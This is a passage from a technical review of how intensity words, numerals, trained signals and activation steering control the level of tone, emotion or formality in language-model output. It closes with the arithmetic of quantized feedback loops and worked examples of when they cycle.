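The researchers also correlated each model's acceptance at different heights with people's:

| Model | "very", English | "slightly", English | "very", Chinese | "slightly", Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
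| Qwen 2.5 72B | never accepted | never accepted | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Llama's answers were much closer to people's in English than in Chinese, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected both English phrases at every height. A table tested in one language therefore may not work when translated into another. The published English figures for "somewhat" are identical to those for the plain adjective in all 11 models, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used as evidence about that word.

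Older models had more basic problems with adverbs. In *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023) tried to recover the order of 24 adverbs from the internal representations of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019. The larger BERT's rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for words of likelihood, such as "perhaps" and "certainly", but only 0.39 for words of degree, from "hardly" to "completely". The researchers point out that adverbs with very different meanings fit into the same sentences. Water can be slightly hot or very hot, and the surrounding text often gives a model no clue which it is. When asked to fill in a missing adverb, the models also tended to choose common words such as "very" whatever the sentence. Current models are far better at language in general, but rare adverbs may still be riskier choices than common ones.

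### Negated phrases

The meaning of a negated adverb can depend on word order. "Not very tall" covers everything that falls short of very tall, whereas "very not tall" means something close to very short. Gao and colleagues tested both and found that the models distinguished them. As a plant's height increased, the models' acceptance of "very not tall" fell earlier and more steeply than their acceptance of "not very tall".

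It is unclear whether the models understood negated phrases. The abstract lists these phrases among the models' failures, but the results section reports that the models clearly understood them. The researchers collected no human answers for negated phrases and instead compared the models with a curve from a formula. The formula follows the phrases' logical meaning, but in conversation "not very tall" often means fairly short.

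In Lorge and Pierrehumbert's tests, the older models often filled a gap with "not" even where it contradicted the rest of the sentence. For example, a model had to complete "If it is often special, then it is at least ___ special", where "sometimes" is correct. BERT was right 35% of the time when the researchers counted such negations as errors, and 88% of the time when they ignored negations and took the model's next suitable choice.

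People also agree less about what negative probability words mean than about what positive ones mean, so a conversion table can use "slightly informal" instead of "not very formal".

### Rewording the rest of the prompt

Designers reword the instructions around the phrase for the level as well as the phrase itself. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes matter for ordinary test questions by altering the questions in standard benchmarks, without changing the correct answers, and comparing models' accuracy before and after.

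Paraphrasing reduced most models' accuracy only slightly. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered average accuracy across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by less than 1.2 points for each of six open models. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points. Typos and similar changes to words reduced accuracy more for every model, by between 6 and 10 points. Adding characters such as quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt caused the largest average drop, about 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

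GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer than the originals, so human rewording could be more harmful. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a far larger effect, with an average accuracy gap of 74.7 points between the best and worst valid phrasings across eight models and three benchmarks. Part of the contrast may come from how the two studies summarize their results, because a gap between best and worst can only grow as researchers try more phrasings.

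Romanou and colleagues also report that prompt changes account for up to half of the variation in whether a model answers correctly. They ran each prompt only once, so this share includes any randomness in the model's answers. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

These benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so a small change in meaning can leave a model's answer the same, but it could still change a formality score. Experiments on graded qualities suggest that the words around the intensity word matter less than the intensity word itself. Chang and colleagues tried telling models not to change anything else, giving them specific advice on how to raise formality, and asking them to explain their edits, but none of this helped much. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of advice in 12 languages, tested three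 wordings of an instruction to adopt a persona. For 14 of 17 language features, the persona's effect kept the same direction across wordings and varied only in size, though that variation matters for a program that needs a particular level.

Gao and colleagues also reworded their question in four ways, and the models' answers agreed at least 97% of the time. This agreement is not clear evidence of robustness, because one of the four versions reversed the question by asking whether the premise was true based on the hypothesis. The models seem to have responded to the familiar type of task and answered the usual question.

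Recent experiments on other tasks confirm that a prompt tuned for one model may help or hurt another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts for solving chess puzzles on models other than the ones they were optimized for. Of 49 transfers, 31 helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred prompts reduced accuracy on a logical inference test by 1.4% on average. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models of the same family.

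### Choosing phrases by measurement

The practical answer is to do what Zhou's group did: measure the candidates on the model that will use them, and choose the set closest to the wanted levels. Suppose a company wants five levels of formality, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It has its model answer a sample of real customer questions with each of eight phrases and gets these invented averages:

| Phrase | Measured formality |
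|---|---|
| very casual | 0.12 |
| casual | 0.22 |
| slightly casual | 0.33 |
| neutral | 0.58 |
| slightly formal | 0.61 |
| formal | 0.74 |
| very formal | 0.78 |
| ceremonial | 0.93 |

Someone choosing by intuition might pick "very casual", "casual", "neutral", "formal" and "very formal", which differ from the five levels by 0.07 on average. Replacing "casual" with "slightly casual" and "very formal" with "ceremonial" reduces the average difference to 0.04. "Formal" and "very formal" also measure too close together to be worth separate rows. No phrase on the list is near 0.5, so the company should write a few more phrases between "slightly casual" and "neutral" and measure them.

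The last step is to test the chosen phrases on new questions, because with many candidates, some will look accurate on the first set by luck, which makes them more likely to be chosen.

Choosing the phrases takes almost no computing. Sorted by measured level, 20 candidates give 184,756 possible sets of ten, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. The expense is in producing and scoring the answers. If answers to different questions vary by 1.2 steps on a ten-level scale, which is typical of GPT-4 in Zhou's study, then knowing a phrase's average to within a quarter of a step takes about 90 questions:

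(1.96 × 1.2 / 0.25)² ≈ 89

Twenty phrases then need about 1,800 answers, and testing the chosen ten on new questions needs another 900. A formula can score all 2,700 with very little computation. If a model judges them instead, at ten comparisons per answer, it has to make 27,000 comparisons for one quality on one model. Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons needed by first rating a library of 300 answers thoroughly, then comparing each new answer only with library answers of similar strength. In a simulation, this took as little as a third of the usual number. A company can also start with 20 questions per phrase, drop the phrases that are clearly unsuitable, and measure only the rest precisely.

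Having a judge score each answer directly takes even less work. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Dosing* for activation steering, where they varied the steering strength instead of a phrase. They measured seven traits, such as humor and flattery, using ten questions per trait and ten answers per question, and then picked the strengths that should give scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. On new questions, the average errors for three models were between 4.7 and 6.2 points. These averages include only the targets that the measurements showed were reachable, which were 14 to 22 of the 28 for each model. A table of phrases is also limited to the scores its phrases can reach.

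This work applies to only one model, and developers replace models often. When Jin and colleagues trained their steering component further, the strength needed for a flattery score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so the old setting would have overshot even though the underlying language model had not changed. After a model update, a designer can first remeasure a few phrases from different parts of the table, then repeat the full selection if any results have changed by more than the application can tolerate.

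## Comparisons of words with numerals and other control signals

A table of phrases has gaps between its rows, even if its designer measures the phrases carefully. The program's numeric score has no such gaps, so the obvious alternative is to put the number in the prompt. Developers can also train a model to respond to a special signal, or change the model's internal state while it generates text. Few experiments give a model the same score both as a number and as words, and most of those also vary something else.

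### Emotions as words, worded scales, numerals and emojis

The closest test of the conversion itself comes from research on communication aids for people who cannot speak. Such an aid could turn a few keywords and a chosen emotion into a full sentence. Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment*, compared four ways of telling the model which emotion to express. Two of them break the emotion down into valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how much energy it has) and dominance (how much control the person has over it):

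| Format | Angry | Furious |
|---|---|---|
| emotion word | angry | furious |
| worded scales (valence, arousal, dominance) | very low, high, moderate | very low, very high, high |
| numerals from −5 to +5 | −5.0, +2.5, 0.0 | −4.0, +4.0, +1.0 |
| emoji | a matching face | a matching face |

The researchers took the numerals from an existing set of ratings and converted them to words using a table of five phrases, from "very low" to "very high". This conversion loses some information. For example, "devastated" and "embarrassed" both become very low valence, high arousal and low dominance, although their numeric arousal ratings are +1.0 and +2.5 respectively.

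GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B wrote sentences for 18 emotions in each format. About 200 people, half for each model, then saw an emotion in one format and chose the best fit from four sentences, one written from each format. Random guessing would pick each format's sentence 25% of the time. Participants who saw emotion words chose the sentence written from the emotion word 61.9% of the time for GPT-4 and 57.5% for Llama. Participants who saw worded scales chose GPT-4's worded-scale sentence 52.0% of the time, but Llama's sentences did not match their expectations, whichever format Llama had received.

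The researchers also calculated the entropy of the choices, which is lower when more people choose the same kind of sentence:

| Format the participant saw | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| emotion word | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| worded scales | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| numerals | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| emoji | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Numerals had the worst entropy for GPT-4, but for Llama the worded scales had worse entropy than numerals. The paper incorrectly says that numerals were worst for both models.

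In a second task, participants rated single sentences, seeing the emotion in the same format as the model had. For GPT-4, emotion words conveyed the emotion better than numerals (p = 0.002). They also led to sentences that participants were more likely to say themselves, compared with emojis (p = 0.005) and numerals (p = 0.044). For Llama, worded scales conveyed the emotion better than numerals (p = 0.018), the only significant result that compares these two formats directly. Four formats make six pairs for each question, and the usual correction for six tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. If the published p-values are uncorrected, only the results with p = 0.002 and p = 0.005 meet that threshold.

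A bigger problem is that participants had to interpret the numerals themselves. Someone who sees "−4.0, +2.5, −2.5" has to work out that this means embarrassment before judging any sentence. Choudhury and colleagues trained participants to read the scales but acknowledge that the scales remained difficult. The poor agreement on numerals may therefore reflect participants' difficulty reading them rather than a failure by the model. In the paper's example for "anxious", the numerals gave a good sentence, "I'm really stressed about the math finals this semester", while the worded scales gave a rambling one about studying hard.

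Participants who saw emotion words didn't have to read any scales. For GPT-4, they chose sentences from the other three formats combined only 38.1% of the time, which is good evidence that naming an emotion works better than giving its coordinates. However, the prompts also differed in that the model first had to explain what valence, arousal and dominance mean when it was given scales. And "furious" names both an emotion and its strength, so its success doesn't show that "very high" works better than +4.0.

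### Personality scores with and without adjectives

Two studies of personality prompts seem to offer another comparison, because one used scores alone and the other added adjectives to the scores. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova et al., 2025) used prompts that described a Big Five trait, gave a score from 1 to 5 and asked the model a question about its preferences or views. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku. Eight people rated a sample of 288 texts, and GPT-4o rated the rest with the same instructions.

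The models did worst with middle scores. Texts that missed a requested middle level nearly always came across as high or low, often in the direction of the model's existing tendency. Claude 3 Haiku tended to write with low extraversion and low neuroticism whatever level was requested. Molchanova and colleagues conclude that requesting only a high or a low level makes more sense.

Their measurements are weak for some traits. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4o's ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.44 points for openness but 1.77 for neuroticism. If people's ratings were spread evenly over the five values, always answering 0 would give an average error of only 1.2. The finding that models struggle with neuroticism may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's trouble recognizing it.

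*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) added three descriptions to each of five levels. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The prompt lists all the descriptions and then states the number the model should follow. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions such as "How often do you cheer people up?" at levels 1, 3 and 5 for each of 16 traits. Compared with the models' neutral answers, scores were mostly far lower at level 1, about the same at level 3 and far higher at level 5.

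This appears to solve Molchanova's problem with middle scores, but the models also answered on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model could pass the test by copying the requested number into its answer without using the adjectives. The descriptions for level 1 give some reason to suspect this. A character described at level 1 as "occasionally empathetic" should choose "occasionally" when asked how often it comforts people, and that answer counts as 3. A model that answers 1 instead is following the number.

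Chittem and colleagues compared their method with a prompt that only describes someone with a high level of the trait. That prompt did very badly. For example, describing Claude as a warm person lowered its warmth score by 2.6 points. This is so odd that a fault in the test seems at least as likely an explanation as a misunderstanding by the model.

Neither study isolates the effect of words. Molchanova's group used no prompts that stated the degree in words, and Chittem's group never tested the numbers or the adjectives alone. The two groups also used different models, traits and measures, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect either. A proper test would give the same models a number, a description or both, and have people rate ordinary text written from each prompt.

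### Training a model on numeric labels

Developers can train a model to give "3 out of 4" a specific meaning instead of relying on its usual meaning. SteerLM, an early method from 2023, did this. In the version that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, one model learns from human ratings to score responses for qualities such as complexity and verbosity. That model then labels a large collection of conversations on a scale from 0 to 4, and developers train the main model on the labeled conversations. They can also train it further on its own labeled responses. Someone who later requests a verbosity of 3 gets text like the examples that had that label.

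This training gives the number a meaning but does not guarantee that the output reaches the requested level, because the model learns to predict text that someone else wrote and nothing checks the level of its own writing. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges this weakness and introduces a second version, in which the model writes several responses to each request and is trained to favor those whose predicted scores better match the requested ones.

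*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared training on numeric labels with training on feedback in words. The model trained on words stayed close to its original writing style. The model trained on numbers, using the researchers' version of SteerLM, drifted far from that style and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned it a very low probability. But the researchers had changed SteerLM's training procedure, so those changes may have caused the drift, rather than the use of numbers.

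### Continuous signals

SteerLM's labels are still separate steps. Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, trained models to read a value that can vary smoothly. A language model turns every piece of text in its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. CIE learns one embedding for the low end of a scale and one for the high end, then mixes them in proportion to the target:

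signal = low + (target − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × (high − low)

If the two endpoint embeddings stand for 20 and 200 words, a request for 110 words uses their midpoint. The prompt contains no phrase or numeral for the length.

The researchers tested the method on response length, which a program can count. They compared it with a plain instruction to answer "in exactly" a given number of words, and with Ruler, a method that trains the model on a set of separate length tokens. For requests of up to 150 words, the share of responses within 10 words of the target was:

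| Model | Number in the prompt | Separate trained tokens | Continuous signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 15.5% | 62.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.6% | 49.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 24.3% | 39.9% | 46.5% |

The two trained methods used the same training examples, so the difference between the last two columns is good evidence in favor of a continuous signal. The gain over the plain instruction is harder to interpret, because the models in that column had no extra training on length. Even with the continuous signal, only about 5% of responses had exactly the right length on a wider test with targets from 20 to 200 words. A program can count the words in any text, but a similar signal for politeness or sarcasm would first need thousands of texts with reliable scores for those qualities.

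Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *LingGen*, extended the idea to 40 measurable features of text, such as the number of sophisticated words. A small network combines the targets into one embedding and adds it to the marker at the start of the text. The researchers took their targets from real texts and compared LingGen with several other methods:

| Method | How the model gets the targets | Average squared error | Average error in sophisticated words |
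|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | no targets | 2.00 | 3.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | numbers in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.30 |
| MCTune, Llama 2 7B | numbers in the prompt, with training | 2.44 | 5.16 |
| MCTune, OPT 350M | numbers in the prompt, with training | 11.46 | 5.84 |
| LingGen, OPT 350M | trained embedding | 1.08 | 1.28 |

LingGen and the last version of MCTune use the same small language model and both involve training, so this comparison largely avoids the problem with CIE's plain instruction. Numbers written as text did far worse than the embedding. They even did worse than giving the model no targets, perhaps because a model with 350 million parameters is poor at interpreting numbers.

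Elgaar and Amiri expressed each feature in standard deviations, so the squared error between two unrelated texts averages 2, which is what the model without targets scored. A text that was average in every feature would score 1. LingGen's 1.08 is therefore no better overall than always aiming for the average, although it controls some features, such as the number of sophisticated words, much more closely. LingGen also writes at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it demonstrates the control signal but could not replace a modern assistant.

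A separate signal can also be harder to override than words in a prompt. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read 844 features of the upcoming text through a channel that the conversation cannot change. The model responded more strongly to this signal than comparable open models did to prompts or activation steering, and it kept following the signal when adversarial prompts contradicted it. But the training data marked each feature only as present, absent or unspecified, so the model learned which features to include but not how much of each.

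### Changing the model's internal state

Activation steering needs no retraining. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of it on people. The researchers fed a version of Llama 3 8B thousands of Reddit comments labeled by emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activations and subtracted the average for the other categories, which gave a direction associated with that emotion, such as joy. As the model writes, the program multiplies this direction by a strength λ and adds it to the model's internal state at every layer.

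The study had 190 participants, and each read 48 texts, covering six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They rated the texts from 0 to 7 for each emotion:

| Emotion | Comments used | Rating at λ = 0 | Rating at λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| disgust | 881 | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| fear | 814 | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| anger | 5,682 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| sadness | 3,622 | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| joy | 19,440 | 2.57 | 3.83 |
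| surprise | 5,839 | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering for surprise had no useful effect, possibly because surprise is a less coherent category. The dataset has 27 emotion labels, and the standard way of reducing them to six combines curiosity and confusion with surprise. A lack of examples can't be the reason, because disgust and fear had the fewest comments and responded best.

Joy peaked at 4.63 with a strength of 0.30 and then fell, so a program that kept increasing the strength would have made the text less joyful. Comprehensibility also dropped as the strength rose, and Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of around 0.15. In earlier tests, text at strengths above 0.35 was often incoherent. Steering can also affect neighboring emotions. Steering toward anger raised an automatic classifier's disgust score from 0.2 to above 0.5, while its anger score only reached about 0.2.

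The study didn't test prompts containing "slightly angry" or "very angry", so it doesn't show whether steering gives finer control than words. It also doesn't establish which steering strength λ produces a given rating. A program meant to produce an anger rating of 3 would first have to measure this, as Jin and colleagues did for their traits.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, built the target into the method, which they call Pre-Control. They trained a small network to look at the model's internal state partway through a response and predict the score that the finished response will get. At each step, the program nudges the internal state h in the direction that reduces the squared difference between this prediction V and the target τ:

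new h = h − α × (gradient of (V − τ)²) = h − 2α(V − τ) × (gradient of V)

The correction is proportional to V − τ, the gap between the predicted score and the target. With a target of 0.8 and the same gradient, a predicted score of 0.5 produces three times the correction that a score of 0.7 does. The correction is zero at 0.8 and reverses direction above it. Ordinary activation steering, in contrast, keeps adding the same amount even after the text has reached the target level.

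Zhang and colleagues tested Pre-Control on two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, with targets for five qualities at once on a scale from 0 to 4. A response counted as a success only if it matched all five targets, and responses that matched without any intervention were excluded. Prompts that explained the scale and stated the target numbers succeeded between 2% and 9% of the time, and Pre-Control between 7% and 31%. At its highest, Pre-Control's success rate was 30.68%, which was 5.1 times that of the numeric prompts (6.06%) and 1.8 times that of the best alternative (16.67%). Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe the 5.1 as the ratio to the best alternative.

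Pre-Control helped more responses hit the target exactly, but it improved the average distance from the target much less. For Llama on general conversations with high targets, the total error over the five qualities was 2.17 points with numeric prompts and 2.16 with Pre-Control, so the responses that missed must have been slightly further off on average. Pre-Control also learned its predictions from one automatic judge's scores, so any errors in that judge's scoring carry over to the text.

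Another approach changes the probabilities of the next word instead of the internal state. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts words into numbers, the reverse of a conversion table. It finds a word such as "funny" in a user's prompt and replaces it with a slider. Most systems with sliders write the slider's value into the prompt, for example "on a scale from 0 to 10". This one uses the value to adjust how strongly "funny" influences each word the model chooses. The method needs no training, and the researchers report stronger and better-calibrated control than with numbers in the prompt. In a study with 12 people, participants got closer to the style they wanted with the sliders than by rewriting prompts.

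### Effort levels as trained words

Developers train models to respond to the reasoning effort settings "low", "medium" and "high", although these look like ordinary intensity words. Reasoning here means the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), the low setting of OpenAI's o3-mini favors speed, medium balances speed with accuracy, and high lets the model "think harder" but makes the user wait longer.

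*K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model trained on examples of low, medium and high reasoning effort, each with its own marker at the start of the reasoning. High effort uses the plain thinking marker, while medium and low use markers labeled fast and faster. The model could have learned the same behavior from any three symbols, since the training examples supply the meaning. On difficult mathematics and science questions, higher levels gave longer responses and better results. Response length was fairly consistent at the low and medium levels but varied widely at the high level, which the developers take as a sign that the model can adapt to the difficulty of the problem.

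With levels that adapt in this way, "high" does not correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, measured reasoning length in OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six kinds of reasoning problem. For arithmetic, the reasoning was about as long at high effort as at low effort, and the relative differences on the other problems were small. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit. The limit has no effect on easy problems, which the model can solve well within it, so all three words produce about the same amount of reasoning on them.

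Other models and tasks show larger differences. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of how well models follow US employment law, Claude Sonnet 4.6's visible reasoning grew from 908 characters at low effort to 2,954 at high effort. Reasoning also increased in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B. Hu and Wang may have found only small differences because their problems were easy. The setting may also have had little effect for some technical reason, in which case their results would not show how the models normally respond to the three levels.

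Newer systems have more levels. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) has models pick their own effort for a task, with options from "low" to "xhigh" or "max". The description of the top level is "the most thinking this model offers". That phrase is easy to understand but relative to the model, so "high" may not mean the same amount of thinking after a program switches to another model.

Activation steering can control the length of reasoning more finely. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) pushed a model's internal state toward or away from the direction associated with finishing. Length changed roughly in step with steering strength up to 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about 1% for strengths up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the extra length came from the model getting stuck in loops.

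### Choosing between them

The methods differ at least as much in what they require as in how precise they are:

| Control | Precision | Access needed | Main cost | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intensity word in the prompt | a few levels, uneven unless measured | prompt only | measuring phrases for each model | anyone can read it |
| number in the prompt | good for values a model can copy, doubtful for style | prompt only | defining the scale | clear once the reader knows the scale |
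| trained numeric label | limited by the ratings used in training | training | rated examples and a training run | needs a key |
| continuous signal | fine steps, tested mainly on countable features | training and a special input | measured examples and a training run | not visible in the prompt |
| activation steering | fine steps within a narrow range | internal state | labeled examples and calibration | the strength means nothing by itself |
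| Pre-Control | aims at an exact score, usually misses when five must match | internal state | a trained predictor and extra computation at every step | the target is clear, the edits are not |
| trained effort level | usually three to five levels | a setting the developer provides | longer responses at higher levels | clear, but relative to the model |

A company that uses a commercial model through its public interface cannot use most of the options in this table. It can write words or numbers in the prompt and use whatever settings the developer offers.

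The main advantages of words are that they work without special access to the model and that people can check them. Methods that need more access are not always better. Castillo and colleagues cite AxBench, a comparison in which activation steering performed poorly next to simple prompts. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, carefully chosen phrases also had a lower average level error than steering. Words are especially useful when the language has a name for the exact state, such as "furious" or "embarrassed", because the name conveys things that a few scores leave out. They also suit settings where users choose the level themselves, as with the communication aids that Choudhury's group had in mind.

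Numerals work better than words when a quality is measured in units that a model can count or copy, such as the shares of working time in Tabach's experiment. They also avoid the error from the conversion table. This matters most to a program that makes small corrections, if the model responds to such small differences. Molchanova's results suggest that a middle score can be hard for a model to hit when the quality has no units, even if the prompt describes it.

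A prompt can also combine words and numerals, such as "fairly formal (0.7, where 0 is a text to a friend and 1 is a legal contract)". Putting a numeric range beside a probability word helped people read it as intended, but whether the combination helps models is still untested, since Chittem's group didn't test the parts separately. The word and the number also have to agree. If 1 means cold on a scale from 1 to 5, describing it as "mildly warm" gives the model conflicting instructions.

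## Calculating how a feedback loop behaves when its score is put into words

A program that converts a score into a word discards part of the score, because every score in the same row of the conversion table gets the same word. In a feedback loop, the program scores a draft and returns the score to the model as text, and the model tries again, so the effects of this loss can build up or cancel out. Engineers call replacing a continuous value with one from a limited set "quantization". Their results on quantization and some simple arithmetic show which conversion tables let a loop reach its target and which can keep it going back and forth forever.

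### The cost of rounding once

A table of N words can convey at most log₂ N bits of information each time the program uses it, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It conveys that much only if all the words are used equally often and the model responds differently to each. The ten words in Tabach's experiment produced five different median settings, so they conveyed roughly as much as five words could.

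Suppose the rows all have width D and each word stands for the midpoint of its row. The largest possible error is then D/2, for a score at the edge of a row. If scores spread evenly within the rows, the average squared error is:

(1/D) × ∫ e² de, from −D/2 to D/2, which equals D²/12

The square root, D/√12, is the typical error, about 29% of a row's width. On a scale from 0 to 100:

| Words | Row width | Largest error | Typical error | Bits per word, at most |
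|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 5.8 | 2.3 |

Gray and Neuhoff's *Quantization* (1998) traces the D²/12 rule to 1948 papers on digital signals and, in a disguised form, to 1898. The rule works well when scores vary widely compared with the row width. Widrow, Kollár and Liu's *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (1996) shows that it is very accurate for scores with a bell-shaped distribution if the standard deviation is at least one row width. The rule fails when scores cluster. If every score is 79 or 81 and the table has five rows, the words stand for 70 and 90, so every error is 9 points instead of a typical 5.8.

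The scores in a feedback loop cluster because the program pushes them all toward one target. Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, found that rounding the measurements in a feedback loop can make it behave chaotically, in ways that treating the rounding as random noise would not predict. That paper deals with unstable systems, whose errors grow unless something corrects them. A draft doesn't change until the model rewrites it, so the problem is easier here, but a designer still has to work out the effect of the rounding step by step.

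A loop can also make up for the information lost when a score is put into a single word. Three intensity words, each paired with "more" or "less", give six possible messages, or 2.6 bits. Three tries can carry up to 7.8 bits, which is more than the 6.7 needed to pick one of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100.

### A loop with three words

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, not measurements of any model. A program wants a formality of 63 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the first draft scores 40. The program stops when a draft is within 3 points of the target, so its stopping zone runs from 60 to 66. After each draft it calculates:

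error = target − level

A positive error means the draft needs more formality, and a negative one means it needs less. The size of the error determines the word:

| Size of error | Word | Intended step |
|---|---|---|
| over 3, up to 10 | slightly | 5 |
| over 10, up to 22.5 | moderately | 15 |
| over 22.5 | considerably | 30 |

The boundaries at 10 and 22.5 are halfway between the intended steps, so the program always picks the word whose intended step is closest to the error. The model then moves the draft by its own step for that word:

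new level = level + step, if the error is positive

new level = level − step, if the error is negative

If the model's steps match the intended ones, the loop works well. The first error is 23 points, so the program sends the instruction "considerably more formal", and the new draft scores 70. That is 7 points too high, so the program sends "slightly less formal", and the next draft scores 65, which is close enough.

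Now suppose the model moves the draft 12 points for both "slightly" and "moderately", and 30 for "considerably". The first revision still takes the draft from 40 to 70, but "slightly less formal" then lowers it to 58, which is 5 points too low, and "slightly more formal" raises it back to 70. The draft alternates between 70 and 58 indefinitely, even though every request is in the right direction.

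### When a step can jump across the stopping zone

The stopping zone is 6 points wide, twice the tolerance of 3. A fixed step of 6 points or less can't jump across it, so repeated steps must eventually end inside. For example, if "slightly" moves a draft by 6 points, a draft just above the zone, at 66.1, lands at 60.1, which is still inside. The intended step of 5 is small enough, but the model's step of 12 isn't. With a 12-point step, a draft that is 7 points too high becomes 5 points too low and then 7 points too high again. Any error between 3 and 9 points leads to a similar cycle.

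Stronger words can cause cycles too. If "moderately" moved the draft by 30 points, an error of 15 would become −15 and then 15 again. To rule this out, each word's step should be at most twice the lower limit of its row:

| Word | Row starts above | Largest safe step | Intended step | Model's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slightly | 3 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| moderately | 10 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| considerably | 22.5 | 45 | 30 | 30 |

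If a safe step overshoots the target, the remaining error is smaller than any in that step's row, so the program either stops or moves on to a weaker word. Otherwise, the draft moves closer to the target by the full step. The loop must therefore stop, as long as every word produces its step.

A loop that breaks the condition can still stop, depending on where it starts. With steps of 12, 12 and 30, a first draft at 51 reaches the target in one revision. Of the 101 whole-number starting levels from 0 to 100, 55 lead to a stop and the other 46 to an endless cycle. A designer who tries the loop on only three or four drafts could miss the cycle.

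Engineers call such a repetition a limit cycle, and it is well known in digital power supplies. *Modeling of Quantization Effects in Digitally Controlled DC–DC Converters* (Peng, Prodić and colleagues, 2007) studied circuits whose controller can choose only from a fixed set of settings. Such a circuit can settle only if one of the settings gives a voltage that the sensor reads as correct. There is always such a setting if the voltages they give are spaced more finely than the range the sensor reads as correct. *Digital Control of Resonant Converters* (Peretz and Ben-Yaakov, 2010) similarly found that limit cycles occur when the controller's smallest step changes the output too much.

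In one simulation by Peng and colleagues, the circuit oscillated even though a suitable setting was available, because tiny fluctuations near the boundary between two settings made the controller jump back and forth by a full setting. The oscillation disappeared when the researchers made the settings four times finer.

A loop that never stops, such as one that adjusts a chatbot's tone throughout a long conversation, can oscillate under a steady drift. Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues (2017), in *Switched control for quantized feedback systems*, analyzed a system in which a constant disturbance raises the error by 1.2 units at every step, but the controller can correct it only by whole units. A correction of 1 leaves 0.2 units per step. The error rounds to zero until these leftovers add up to more than half a unit. The controller then overshoots, and the rounded error ends up swinging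 between −1 and 1. The team halved the swing by changing what the controller does when the rounded error is zero. A chatbot that becomes a little more formal with every reply could cause the same pattern, even if it follows each correction exactly.

### How many words a loop needs

In theory, a table needs only two words to keep a loop's error from growing without limit. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved how many different messages a controller needs to do this, which depends on the factor by which the error grows between corrections. If that factor is at least 1 and less than 2, two messages are enough. A draft's error doesn't grow by itself, so its factor is 1, and the table needs only "more" and "less".

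However, the steps have to shrink. In the simplest version of the method, the program tracks the largest error still possible and moves the draft by half of it each time. With a target of 63, the largest possible error starts at 63, so the steps are 31.5, 15.75, 7.9 and so on. A draft that starts at 40 moves to 71.5, 55.8 and then 63.6, where the loop stops. The loop needs at most five revisions from any starting level.

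Random variation in the model's steps limits this method. If each step can be off by up to B points, the error eventually stays within 2B, and Kostina and colleagues note that this is the best guarantee possible. If B is 2, the score can still be up to 4 points above or below the target, which is outside the example's tolerance.

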